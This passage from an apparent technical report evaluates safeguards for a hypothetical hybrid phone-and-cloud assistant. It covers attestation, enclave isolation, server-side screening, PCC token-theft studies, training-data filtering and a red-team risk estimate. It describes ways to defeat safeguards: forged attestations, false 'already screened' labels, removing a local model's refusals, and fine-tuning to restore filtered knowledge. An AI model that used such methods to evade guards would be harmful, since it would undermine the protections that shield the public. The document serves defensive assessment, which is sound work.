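Other failures come from checking the certificates badly. Some old Android versions can produce an attestation in software, signed with a key that appears in Android's public source code, so anyone can forge one. An attacker can also add certificates containing false information to the end of a genuine chain. Google therefore tells developers to trust only the attestation record closest to the root. Google's verification library handles such cases and is safer than code that Tern's maker writes from scratch.

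Attestation can also fail without a leaked key. Apple warns that a compromised device could pass attestation and act as a broker, producing valid attestations for altered apps on other devices. For each device, Apple gives developers an approximate count of the keys attested for their app over the past 30 days. If most devices have one or two keys and a single phone has 300, that phone may be serving many altered copies. Honest users also raise the count when they reinstall the app, so Apple recommends investigating spikes rather than blocking users on this number alone.

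Google provides similar signals. Play Integrity can report a level for how often an app on one device has requested a verdict in the last hour. For standard requests, the highest level means more than 50. Newer Key Attestation certificates include the approximate number of certificates issued to the device in 30 days. These counts can expose a busy broker, but someone who alters a single phone for personal use would have no reason to raise them.

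Published percentages about attestation can be mistaken for bypass rates, which measure how many altered devices still pass. When Google tightened Play Integrity in May 2025, it estimated that responses with the device label would fall by about 0.4%, and those with the strong label by about 14.5%. These figures describe how many devices stopped qualifying under the new rules. A bypass rate is hard to measure in normal use because the server can't distinguish a successful bypass from an unaltered phone. Unless a vendor has tested a known set of altered devices, an assessor should record the rate as unknown.

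### Android's AISeal

On 7 October 2026, Google announced AISeal, a new form of isolation for Android (Ang and Jiang, 2026, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*). AISeal is a protected virtual machine for AI services that handle personal information. A virtual machine is a separate system running on the same hardware. A small program called a hypervisor controls which memory each system can use, and it prevents the main Android system from reading the protected one's memory.

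Suppose an assistant needs to summarise a user's day from emails, messages and calendar entries. The protected machine would hold the database, run the assistant and the model, and release only the finished summary. Malware that had taken over the main Android system could not read the whole database. Ang and Jiang say the design is meant to protect personal data even after the main system is fully compromised.

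AISeal currently uses AppSearch, Android's search and storage library, as its example of a protected database, and phone makers can use their own database instead. Running models inside AISeal still depends on what Ang and Jiang call "future integrations with AICore", so a developer cannot yet count on it to protect Gemini Nano. The announcement is also not evidence that Tern could put its own model there.

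AISeal's value depends on what the provider wants to protect:

| What needs protection | What AISeal offers |
|---|---|
| User's data | The main purpose, with a protected database already part of the design |
| Weights | Possible protection once models run inside; none for a copy stored elsewhere |
| Guard | Possible protection if a guard runs inside and every prompt and answer must pass through it |

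The controls on outgoing data are meant to stop raw personal information from leaving the protected machine. They are not a safety guard, which has to check whether an answer could help someone do harm, even if the answer contains no personal information.

The main Android system normally still handles the keyboard and the screen, so malware in control of it could read a question as the user types it and the summary when it appears. The malware could also send its own questions to the assistant. Isolation would limit how much of the database the malware could obtain this way only if the assistant restricted its answers.

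The security of the hypervisor, pKVM, has strong independent support. Google announced that pKVM had achieved Level 5 in SESIP, a security certification scheme for connected devices. SecurityWeek quotes a description of that level as resistance to highly skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. The certification concerns the hypervisor and does not establish that the database, the assistant or a future model service inside the machine is free of mistakes.

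Much of the benefit of isolation goes to users whose phones are attacked by someone else. An owner who wants to alter the assistant may control the boot process and could try to start the phone without the expected hypervisor. The server, or the service that supplies the model's key, would then need attestation to detect that the phone had not started properly. Without that check, isolation might protect the contents of a running virtual machine, but there would be no proof that a particular phone was using one.

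### Running a whole language model in isolation

A provider can avoid the leaks that come with masking by running the entire model inside a TEE or a protected virtual machine. Huang and colleagues list this option alongside ordinary execution and the split arrangements that masking uses. The drawback is that everything the model needs, including memory and fast hardware, must be available inside the protected environment.

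Tern's three billion weights take up 6 GB at 16 bits each, or 1.5 GB if the maker compresses them to 4 bits. The model also stores intermediate results for the conversation so far, which in a typical design of this size take about 0.1 MB per token, or roughly 0.4 GB for 4,000 tokens. The compressed model would therefore need nearly 2 GB of protected memory, about a quarter of the total on a phone with 8 GB, and other apps could not use that memory at the same time.

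The isolated model's speed depends heavily on how fast the isolated area can read memory, because a language model normally reads nearly all its active weights to produce each token. At ten tokens per second, Tern's compressed model would read about 15 GB of weights every second. If the phone reserves its graphics or AI chip for the main system, the isolated model has to use the ordinary processor, which would probably slow it down and drain the battery faster. Giving the isolated area access to the faster chip avoids this, but the phone must then prevent the main system from reading the chip's memory.

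These figures are estimates for a design, not measurements of a product. A vendor that offers whole-model isolation should report the time to the first token, the number of tokens per second and the peak memory, and should name the phone and state the model's size and compression. It should report startup time separately, because the phone may have to decrypt more than a gigabyte before the model can answer. The speed of a 100-million-weight model would be a poor guide to Tern's.

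A guard is much easier to isolate. Apple's two safety models, which Simon observed on a Mac, have 300 million weights each. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up about 150 MB, a tenth as much as Tern's language model. Isolating only the guard would protect its weights and threshold, but an attacker could still skip it and call the language model directly.

Isolating both the model and the guard would leave fewer openings for attack, provided the model could be reached only through the guard. The owner could still send them unlimited prompts. AISeal runs several services in one protected machine to save memory and battery. If Tern did the same, its safety would depend partly on the barriers between those services.

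### Owners of old and modified devices

Attestation cannot distinguish someone who alters a phone to evade a guard from someone who installs a privacy-focused system or keeps an old phone running. Android Authority reported that hardware-backed checks, previously required by some apps, had become the baseline for every app using Play Integrity, and that power users had relied on the earlier, looser enforcement. Google's 14.5% estimate for the strong label shows how a rule about recent updates can affect devices nobody has tampered with.

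The objection is stronger for an assistant than it may first appear. Suppose the owner of an old phone asks Tern whether two heart medicines are safe together, and the server refuses because the phone fails attestation. The user loses the cloud model's better answer and the cloud guard. If the app then falls back to the local model, which remains on the phone, the provider has made an honest user less safe.

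Accepting every client without conditions also has drawbacks. Attestation makes it harder to automate thousands of altered copies, and banks or identity services may need more assurance than an assistant that rewrites emails. Tern's maker can always accept doubtful requests sent for a safety check, whatever the phone's verdict, but require stronger evidence for high usage limits, access to the most capable tools, or downloads of new weights.

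Both vendors support graduated responses. Google says Play Integrity does not block anyone itself, and developers decide what to do with a verdict. It suggests asking users of less trusted devices for more verification. When an attestation fails, Apple advises limiting access and monitoring more closely, and warns that blocking people without a proper assessment can harm legitimate users.

Some modified phones can also provide more evidence than a pass or fail result. BMI, Germany's interior ministry, notes in its guidance on digital wallets that Key Attestation could support Android systems without Google Play services. In the yellow boot state, the certificate includes a hash of the key that verified the system. Tern's server could keep a list of keys for alternative systems that Tern's maker has reviewed, and accept locked phones whose key is on the list.

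The same guidance requires the strong label on Android 13 and later but accepts the device label on Android 9 to 12. This keeps some older phones in use, though the evidence about them is weaker. Tern could reasonably give those phones normal access to the cloud guard and ordinary answers, with tighter limits on automated use. It should also show users why a limit applies and how to remove it, since they may only need to install a security update.

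## Moving decisive safeguards off the device

Even with attestation, Tern's server has only indirect evidence that the local guard checked a request. The server doesn't need that evidence if it treats everything the app reports as unverified and makes its own decision about each request it receives.

The server can still safely use what the app reports, as long as a report can only make a safeguard stricter, never looser. If the local guard marks a request as doubtful, the server can refuse it at a lower risk score than usual. If the guard marks it as ordinary, the server screens it as usual. Unaltered phones still contribute warnings, and an altered phone can't weaken the server's usual screening by sending false reports.

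| Measure on Tern's server | Tampering it defeats | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen every request and answer | A disabled or weakened local guard, for requests that arrive | Some delay; the server has to read the text | Requests that stay on the phone; the cloud guard's own mistakes |
| Ignore "already screened" labels | False labels | The provider pays to run its guard on every request | The same as screening |
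| Keep tool permissions on the server | An app that claims permissions its user doesn't have | A short lookup; a stored list of the services each user has linked | Tools that run on the phone; harmful use of a permitted tool |
| Keep the conversation on the server | Deleted or invented turns | Stored text that staff, courts or thieves might obtain | Turns answered on the phone; a task split between accounts |
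| Limit use by account | Automated use and repeated attempts to get past the guard | The provider links requests to a person or device | Slow abuse, extra accounts and stolen credentials |

### Screening without a long wait

Checking the request need not delay an honest user much, because the server can start the guard and the cloud model at the same time and hold back the answer until the guard finishes. This wastes some computation whenever the guard refuses.

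Checking the answer takes longer because the model has to write some of it first. Suppose the cloud model writes 60 tokens a second, an answer has 300 tokens, and each check takes a tenth of a second. If the server waits for the whole answer, the user sees nothing for 5.1 seconds. If it checks after every 50 tokens, the first words appear in about 0.9 seconds. But if the last piece fails, the app has already received the first 250 tokens, and an altered app won't delete them. Tern's server could release most answers in pieces and hold back the whole answer when the request looks doubtful.

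Each check should cover all the text so far, because instructions that are dangerous as a whole can look harmless in pieces. It should also receive the request and the first check's verdict. In the *SAFESHIELD* tests, the final check was much less accurate without the evidence from earlier steps.

### Tools and conversations

Suppose Tern can reorder medicines from a pharmacy. In a weak design, the app sends the cloud model a list of permitted tools with each request, so an altered app can add tools to it. In a stronger design, the server looks up what the user has approved, such as repeat orders of up to £40 a month, and the model can only propose an order. The server checks each proposal against the approval and refuses any that exceed it, even if someone has manipulated the model into proposing them. If the order is allowed, the server contacts the pharmacy itself, using a credential that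 never reaches the phone.

A tap on "Confirm" in the app also comes from the client, so an altered app can send it without showing the user anything. For expensive or irreversible actions, Tern could ask for confirmation through another channel, such as the pharmacy's own app. Whoever controls the phone also controls the tools that run on it, such as the one that reads the calendar, so the server should treat those tools' results as unverified text.

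The server can store each conversation turn it handles, so the app sends only the new message and a conversation ID. An altered app then cannot insert a fake earlier turn in which the assistant agrees to help.

The server has no such record of turns that the local model answered. When the app uploads these turns, the server can screen them and present them to the cloud model as text supplied by the user, not as the assistant's own words. Tern could also keep the rest of the conversation in the cloud after the first escalation, which costs more but leaves fewer gaps in the server's record. Deleting the record a day or so after the last message would limit the loss of privacy.

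### Limits on repeated attempts

Limits on use matter because safeguards will always miss some attempts. Suppose Tern's cloud safeguards stop 199 out of 200 attempts to get a dangerous answer, and each attempt is independent. Someone who can try 1,000 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If the server suspends an account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 2.5%. But with 60 accounts, the same person gets 300 attempts, and the chance rises to 78%.

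The limit is therefore only as strong as it is hard to get another account. It also requires the provider to know which requests come from the same account, and many users would prefer that it didn't. Apple designed PCC to avoid knowing this, so PCC is a good test of how well a provider can control abuse without linking requests to accounts.

### PCC's two access tokens

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that PCC will use a person's data only to answer the request, delete it after replying and never make it available to Apple's staff. It also promises that nobody can direct a particular user's requests to a server they have compromised. Apple still has to keep out people who aren't entitled to use the service, and it does this with two kinds of access token. (These have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a language model processes.)

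1. The device proves to Apple's identity service that it is eligible and receives a Token Granting Token (TGT). Apple knows which device is asking, but signs the TGT without seeing it.
2. The device sends the TGT to a second service, which returns a batch of One-Time Tokens (OTTs). The message passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's network address. Apple limits usage at this step.
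3. Each request carries one OTT, with the TGT inside the encrypted part. A gateway checks the OTT and passes the request to a PCC node, which is a server that runs the model.

A blind signature lets Apple sign a TGT without seeing it. In a toy version with small numbers, Apple publishes 33 and 3, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it, dividing by 33 and seeing whether the remainder matches the number that was signed. Only Apple knows how to compute a signature from a number.

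Suppose the device wants a signature on the number 5. It picks a secret number, 2, cubes it to get 8, and multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The device sends 7 to Apple, which signs it and returns 28. The device divides 28 by its secret number and gets 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14 cubed is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.

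Apple saw 7 and 28 when it issued the signature, and later sees 5 and 14. It can't connect the two pairs, because a different secret number could have disguised a different token as the same 7. Real signatures use numbers hundreds of digits long and extra safeguards, but they hide the token the same way.

A TGT therefore works somewhat like an anonymous account. Apple can count how many OTTs it has issued for a TGT, but it cannot tell from the signature whose TGT it is.

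### What the 2026 tests found

Dittmar and colleagues tested how strictly Apple's servers check these tokens, using their own devices.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens from another Mac | Accepted, whether the researchers swapped the TGT, the OTTs or both |
| Expired OTTs | Refused |
| The same OTT used again | Worked two to five times, then stopped |
| Blank TGT with valid OTTs | Apple Intelligence stopped working |
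| TGT without a valid signature, with valid OTTs | Accepted |

The first result contradicts Apple's documentation, which states that PCC verifies each OTT came from the accompanying TGT. In practice, anyone who holds the tokens can use them.

Reusing an OTT is a smaller problem. To reject a used token, the gateway has to store it until it expires, which the researchers point out is not trivial. If several gateways share their records with a short delay, a token might work a few times before they all reject it. That would fit the result, but the study did not establish the cause.

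Access still required a valid OTT despite the unchecked signature. The missing check matters more for Apple's plans, because Apple includes the TGT in each request so it can act against abuse later. Blocking a TGT at the node would achieve little if the node also accepted invented ones.

In *Too Private to Tell*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues at Ohio State University (2026; not one of the two Zhou groups mentioned earlier) showed that the same tokens, when stolen from one Mac, worked on another, and that Apple counted the usage against the victim's allowance. A Mac that had used up its own allowance regained access immediately with the stolen tokens. If the thief used up the victim's allowance, the victim saw only a message that Apple Intelligence was unavailable. The victim could not cancel the tokens. The attack required the victim to run malware and, in its basic form, to approve a request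 for access.

The two studies disagree about whether an invalid TGT stops a request. Zhou and colleagues read Apple's published server code and found that nodes check every TGT but end the request after a failed check only if a setting, off by default, is turned on. That explains why Dittmar and colleagues could use a TGT without a valid signature, but not why a blank one failed. The blank TGT may have failed a different check, perhaps on the device, before the node examined the signature.

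### What still blocked access

Every request still needed an unexpired OTT signed by Apple. Zhou and colleagues found that OTTs lasted about 12 hours and TGTs at least several days.

The usage limits held up best. In the tests by Dittmar and colleagues, one TGT yielded enough OTTs for about 1,000 requests, after which Apple issued no more until the next day. As few as 400 consecutive requests in a day could trigger a second limit, which disabled the TGT for one to two months. Apple also stopped issuing new TGTs to a device after six in a row.

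The researchers could spread their requests over more tokens, though. Dittmar and colleagues report sending more than 40,000 requests with more than 60 TGTs, all from devices in their laboratory. Apple's limits made them collect tokens from real, eligible devices, which would be expensive for someone planning millions of requests but only a minor obstacle for someone who wants to ask twenty dangerous questions from a single Mac.

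PCC's content filters are a separate barrier. Dittmar and colleagues consider the potential for abuse small, partly because Apple's filters resemble those of other AI models. However, they do not report measuring how well the filters work.

### Apple's response

Apple responded differently to the two teams. It acknowledged the reports from Dittmar and colleagues and clarified its documentation, but as of 30 June 2026 it had not changed the protocol or its checks.

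Apple confirmed the token theft that Zhou and colleagues reported, paid them a bounty and released a fix in macOS 26.2. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.2* credits the team with reporting a flaw that might let an app access sensitive user data, and describes the fix as "improved data protection". The researchers examined the update and found that Apple had moved the TGT to storage that only software with special permission from Apple can read. They do not consider this a complete fix, and wrote in April 2026 that Apple was working on further patches.

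The update makes tokens harder to steal, but a stolen token still works. It protects ordinary users from malware but does much less to stop owners from lending or pooling their own tokens.

Zhou and colleagues also suggest replacing TGT signing keys every few hours instead of every few days. If a stolen TGT lasts five days and the limit resets daily, a thief can use up the victim's allowance about five times. If it lasts six hours, the thief can probably do so only once. Devices would then have to contact Apple's identity service more often.

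A more thorough fix would tie each token to its device, so that a copy would not work on another device. The device could sign every request with a hardware key, as App Attest allows. But if the server can recognise that key, it can also link requests from the same device, which PCC is designed to prevent. Apple would need a way for the device to prove that it holds the right key without revealing which key it is.

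Both studies also predate large changes to the service. According to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026), Apple now gives developers with fewer than two million first-time App Store downloads free access to its models on PCC. Apple also announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it was extending PCC to Google Cloud for its most demanding work, including tasks in which the model uses tools. The results in the table may not apply to the Google Cloud servers.

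If the maker used PCC as Tern's cloud half, requests would probably go from the phone to Apple without passing through Tern's server. In that case, Tern's cloud guard would not screen them, and the maker would depend on Apple's filters.

### Private requests and repeated abuse

Suppose PCC refuses a dangerous request, and the user rewords it 300 times over the following week. Each version arrives through the relay with a different OTT, and the node deletes the request after replying. Apple can tell that one TGT obtained 300 OTTs, which is well within the limits, but by design it keeps no record that the requests were versions of the one PCC had refused.

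An ordinary chat service could detect the pattern after a few attempts and suspend the account. It could also detect someone assembling a dangerous plan from individually harmless questions. PCC can do neither, because it can evaluate only the contents of the current request.

Hiding network addresses removes another common signal for detecting abuse. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that many defences rely on an address's reputation, and that some sites make unfamiliar visitors solve puzzles. Such puzzles would irritate an assistant's users, and today's AI models may well solve them.

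The logging restrictions also affect Apple's ability to improve its safeguards. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a 2024 review based on Apple's announcement, praised the security design but warned that the permitted logs might hold too little information to manage the model's risks. Its example was a gradual change in what users ask, which can make a model less accurate without anyone noticing. A new way of bypassing the guard could go unnoticed for the same reason.

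PCC's tokens contain a possible way to link requests. Dittmar and colleagues found that each OTT includes a value computed from its TGT, so anyone with both tokens and one extra number can tell that they belong together. They report this as a privacy weakness, which Apple reduces by giving the tokens and the number only to the node that handles the request. Someone trying to detect repeated abuse would want this link, but any provider that adds one for safety should expect privacy researchers to object.

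Engineers have proposed credentials that would let a server limit use without identifying users. IETF's *Rate-Limited Tokens* (2024), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, describes tokens that a client can obtain only in limited numbers for each service in a given period. IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ARC* (2026) is motivated by the problem that ordinary tokens work poorly for limiting a particular user, because a client can use each one only once. In other proposals, the server renews a credential after each use. If the guard flags a request, the server can decline to renew the credential, which ends the session without revealing the user's identity.

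Renewal would let a provider punish a dangerous request only if the guard flags it. Renewal would not help against a plan assembled from individually harmless questions, because detecting such a plan requires a record of the questions.

As a compromise, Tern's maker could have the server keep the time and category of each account's flagged requests for 30 days, but delete their text. This would catch the user with 300 rewordings if the guard flagged some of them. It would miss the plan made up of harmless questions, and the maker should record that gap in its assessment.

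Apple itself may be moving towards limited memory. In July, ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, captured an expanded version of Apple's PCC security guide. According to ConductAtlas, the new topics include a protocol for a tool gateway and an agent that handles conversations and tools over a lasting connection, with "bounded cross-request state". If PCC can retain earlier turns in a conversation, it could screen them together, at least until the connection closes. The list of topics does not show whether PCC does this, or whether it decides which tools a user may call.

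### A device that checks the server

PCC's attestation works in the opposite direction from client attestation, giving the device evidence about the server. Before sending a request, the device obtains signed evidence of the software on each PCC node and compares it with a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only nodes running listed software can read it. Apple says that nobody can remove a release from the log undetected, and that it publishes the software itself within 90 days of listing it, or when the relevant updates become available if that is sooner.

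This check protects users from a dishonest or compromised server. It gives Apple no information about the client, and an altered client that skipped it would endanger only the person using that client. A product description that mentions "attested cloud processing" is therefore no evidence that the local guard or router is unaltered.

The user also has to trust whoever controls the signing keys. Trail of Bits noted that Apple effectively owns them, which limits what the evidence proves to an outsider. InfoQ (2026) reports that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not break the chain of verification for the newer servers in Google's data centres.

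Server attestation can still help with safety. A provider could run its guard inside the attested node, next to the model. The guard would screen each request and answer, then delete both, and outside researchers could confirm that the published software included it. Screening each request again on the server is therefore compatible with strong privacy. Safeguards conflict with that privacy only when they require the provider to keep information between requests.

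### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the local model

These measures do not affect requests that never leave the phone. For those requests, filtering the training data can limit what the local model knows, even if its refusals have been removed. An attacker who wants the missing knowledge would then need the cloud model, and the request would have to pass the server's checks.

*Deep Ignorance*, from researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, is the main test of this idea. The researchers trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text on dual-use biology. Each model has 6.9 billion weights, slightly more than twice as many as Tern's.

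The full filter had two stages. First, software searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove, so that ordinary biology texts were not lost just for containing a few blocklisted terms. Both stages together used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

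The researchers used only the blocklist for the main part of training and removed every document it caught, 8.42% of the total. They tried the classifier in the final stage, where it cut the share of removed documents from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

The study measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for it without being dangerous themselves. A model could score 46% on the original set just by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

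The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This took about 10,000 steps, and in each step the model adjusted its weights after a small batch of text. The filtered models still knew much less than the unfiltered one. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within several hundred steps.

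This is a strong result compared with those protections, but each attack run took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars to rent. A determined group could train for much longer or collect better text. The study shows that filtering makes the knowledge more expensive to restore, but not how expensive it can become.

Training the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia text did not raise their scores on the biology questions either. The same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, an alternative protection that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

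### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about unfamiliar text.

Circuit breaking did better on this test, and models with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Adding false information about biology to the training data showed no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

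They argue that the failure matters less when the information is easy to find, because someone who can search for a document can read it without a model. This is reasonable for a single clear document, but less reassuring for a beginner with twenty technical papers, who may need the model to explain and combine them.

For Tern, this means that filtering the weights is not enough if the app also gives the local model a search tool or a document library. The maker should keep sensitive reference material on the server. *Deep Ignorance* suggests a similar arrangement for cloud models, in which the provider lets a filtered model consult a restricted database only for trusted users. A verified pharmacist could then ask Tern's cloud model a question that needs the database, but a copied local model would have neither the knowledge nor access to the database.

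*Deep Ignorance* sized and trained its filtered models for an experiment and did not try to match the best models of that size. It used 550 billion training tokens, far fewer than many current small models are trained on. A better-trained model might infer more of the missing knowledge from what remains. The related studies it cites used even smaller models, all with fewer than 2 billion weights.

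Filtering also works against only some harms. It can remove specialised knowledge, but writing a threatening letter takes only ordinary writing skill, which no filter could remove without ruining the assistant. For such requests, the only safeguards on the phone are the local model's refusals and the local guard.

According to *Deep Ignorance*, some leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. Before relying on such a claim, Tern's maker should ask for those details and test the model both from memory and with the relevant text in the prompt.

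## Estimating how much protection remains

Once Tern's maker has decided which safeguards to move to the server, it needs to estimate how many harmful requests would still get a useful answer, and from which model. It can take most of the steps from published methods for testing safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent and who might try to get past them, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence is sufficient. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a detailed example.

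Neither method was written for a cascade. AISI leaves protection against model theft out of its scope, and Clymer and colleagues consider an assistant that people can reach only through the developer's servers. For Tern, the assessor has to add a step and assume that the attacker has already defeated every safeguard they can change:

1. Choose the attacker, and write down what they control and what resources they have.
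2. List the safeguards, and mark as failed every one that this attacker can change or skip, however well it works on an unaltered phone.
3. Write a set of harmful requests, and pair each with a similar harmless one.
4. Send the harmful requests to the local model without the failed safeguards, and count the useful answers.
5. Send the same requests to the cloud, with any false labels or missing history that the attacker could supply, and count again.
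6. Count the requests that get a useful answer on at least one path.
7. Find out how many of those requests a freely available model would also answer.

### Choosing the attacker

A description of an attacker should cover skill and resources as well as access to the phone, because someone with root access may not know how to retrain a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by their resources. Ordinary users rely on published bypass tools, skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine, professional teams can rebuild larger parts of a system, and well-resourced actors have resources comparable to those of the model's developer.

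As Tse and colleagues point out, ordinary users don't need to remove any safeguards themselves if a professional team publishes a version without them. For a consumer app like Tern, it is therefore sensible to assume an attacker who has root access to their own phone, has a skilled developer's abilities, and shares an altered copy that other people can download.

The description should be specific enough for someone else to test. Clymer and colleagues define their novice attacker as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They also record how long each member of a red team (people who try to get past the safeguards on the developer's behalf) needs to get the harmful requests answered. For an altered phone, the assessor should report the set-up time and the time per request separately. The first altered copy of Tern might take 60 hours to make. After that, each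 request takes seconds, and people who download the copy avoid the 60 hours of set-up.

For the chosen attacker, every safeguard in the app counts as failed, including the local model's trained refusals. Attestation is harder to classify because it stops some altered clients and not others, so it is best measured separately from the main test. Clymer and colleagues treat account bans this way. They let the red team keep its accounts, add the delay each ban would have caused, and have a different team measure how hard it is to get a new account.

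### Writing the requests and grading the answers

A model may fail to carry out a harmful request because it refuses or because it can't do the task. Pairing each harmful task with a similar harmless one helps to distinguish the two. *Lumen-bench* (2026) does this for models that use tools. In one pair, the harmless task is to pay an authorised invoice and the harmful one involves a bribe. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed 105 of 110 harmless tasks and 58 of the 110 harmful ones. Gemma 4 26B completed 89 harmless tasks and no harmful ones. Refusals probably explain why it failed the harmful versions of those 89 tasks. The other 21 pairs provide little evidence about its refusals, because it also failed the harmless versions.

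The twins also give the assessor an early estimate of what an altered local model could do. If Tern's model completes 30% of the harmless twins, a copy without refusals will probably complete roughly 30% of the harmful requests, unless the attacker also teaches it new skills.

Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. In a cascade, answers from the local and cloud models need to be graded against the same reference, such as the cloud model without safeguards. Otherwise a poor answer from the local model could score 1 because that model can't do better even without safeguards.

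### An invented example with 10,000 harmful requests

All the rates in this example are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, Tern's guard escalates every request it catches and refuses none itself.

On an unaltered phone, the guard escalates 9,000 of the 10,000 requests (90%), and the cloud usefully answers 450 of those (5%). The local model usefully answers 200 of the other 1,000 (20%), for a total of 650 useful answers.

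An attacker then stops all escalation and removes the local model's refusals. The altered model usefully answers 30% of the requests, or 3,000. If the attacker had only stopped escalation and the original 20% rate held for all requests, the total would have been 2,000. So stopping escalation accounts for 1,350 of the extra answers, and removing refusals accounts for 1,000.

Another altered client labels every request "already screened" and sends it to the cloud. If the cloud skips screening because of the label, it answers 40% of the requests, or 4,000. If it screens them again, it answers 5%, or 500. The attacker then gets fewer answers than an unaltered phone would give, because the cloud guard also screens the 1,000 requests that the local guard misses.

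If attestation refuses 80% of altered clients, these two cloud figures fall to 800 and 100. The local figure is still 3,000.

Finally, suppose the attacker uses both paths, the cloud screens requests again, and there is no attestation. The altered local model answers 3,000 requests, and the attacker sends the other 7,000 to the cloud. If success on one path is independent of success on the other, the cloud answers 5% of those 7,000, or 350, for a total of 3,350 answered requests.

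| Client and server | Calculation | Useful answers | If the main assumption changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered client | 9,000 × 5% + 1,000 × 20% | 650 | Guard escalates 56%: 1,160 |
| Never escalates | 10,000 × 30% | 3,000 | Altered model answers 15%: 1,500; 60%: 6,000 |
| False label, trusting cloud | 10,000 × 40% | 4,000 | Cloud model answers 20%: 2,000; 60%: 6,000 |
| False label, cloud screens again | 10,000 × 5% | 500 | Cloud answers 2%: 200; 10%: 1,000 |
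| Trusting cloud with attestation | 4,000 × 20% | 800 | Attestation refuses 50%: 2,000; 95%: 200 |
| Screening cloud with attestation | 500 × 20% | 100 | Attestation refuses 50%: 250; 95%: 25 |
| Both paths, cloud screens again, no attestation | 3,000 + 7,000 × 5% | 3,350 | Complete overlap: 3,000; no overlap: 3,500 |

The combined figure best shows where more work would help. With a trusting cloud, an attacker who uses both paths gets 5,800 answers, and repeated screening removes 2,450 of them. After that, halving the cloud's 5% rate would remove only 175 more, while halving the local model's 30% rate would remove 1,425.

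### The assumptions behind the figures

The 90% escalation rate is optimistic for some kinds of request. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a guard built on a model with four billion weights. On the MultiJail benchmark, its F1 score, which combines missed harmful prompts with false alarms, was 0.95, so it caught about 90% of the harmful prompts if it raised no false alarms. On the XSafety benchmark, it caught 56%, and the four other guards tested caught between 38% and 51%. With an escalation rate of 38%, the total for an unaltered phone rises from 650 to 1,430. Tern's maker therefore has to measure the rate on its own users' requests, in the languages they speak.

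Some apps may have no escalation. According to Simon, an app that uses Apple's on-device model must itself choose the cloud model. If the developer writes no rule for risky requests, the escalation rate is zero and the unaltered phone in the example gives 2,000 useful answers.

The 30% for the altered local model has the largest effect on the combined result, and ordinary testing tends to underestimate it. Tse and colleagues say that prompting an intact model gives only a lower bound on its worst behaviour, and that testers get closer to the upper bound by altering the model. They also cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards widens as models get larger. A larger local model could therefore lose more protection to the same attack, even if its refusals looked just as good before release.

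OpenAI published a test of this kind in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI was about to release, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models. The trained model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and in biology it may have done slightly better than existing open models. The method still applies, although the models in that comparison are now old.

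Tern's maker probably doesn't need to go that far. Tse and colleagues recommend only simplified evaluation for open models well below the frontier, and a three-billion-weight model is far below it. Removing the refusals and testing the knowledge already in the model would be a proportionate start.

The cloud's 5% depends on how many attempts the server's account limits allow. Ten independent attempts per request would raise it to about 40%. The real figure should be lower, because a request that has failed nine times is probably difficult. The red team should get as many attempts as a real attacker would.

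The 80% reduction from attestation is an average over clients. Four in five altered phones get nothing from the cloud, while the fifth gets the full 4,000 or 500 answers. The estimate for an attacker who can keep trying different phones, or borrow one that passes, should therefore assume the full number.

The assumption of independence is the easiest to remove, because the assessor can send the same requests down both paths and count those that succeed on at least one. The two paths may also affect each other. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. If Tern's local and cloud models come from the same family, a copy of the local model might help an attacker raise the 5%, so the red team testing the cloud should have a copy too.

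The total number of useful answers can also mislead. Suppose 8,000 of the requests need only ordinary writing skill, such as threatening letters, and 2,000 need specialised knowledge. An altered local model that answers 36% of the first group and 6% of the second gives 3,000 useful answers, but only 120 involve specialised knowledge. Filtering the training data could reduce only those 120. The assessor should report each category separately, since one answer about a dangerous pathogen may matter more than a thousand threatening letters.

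### What a freely available model would answer anyway

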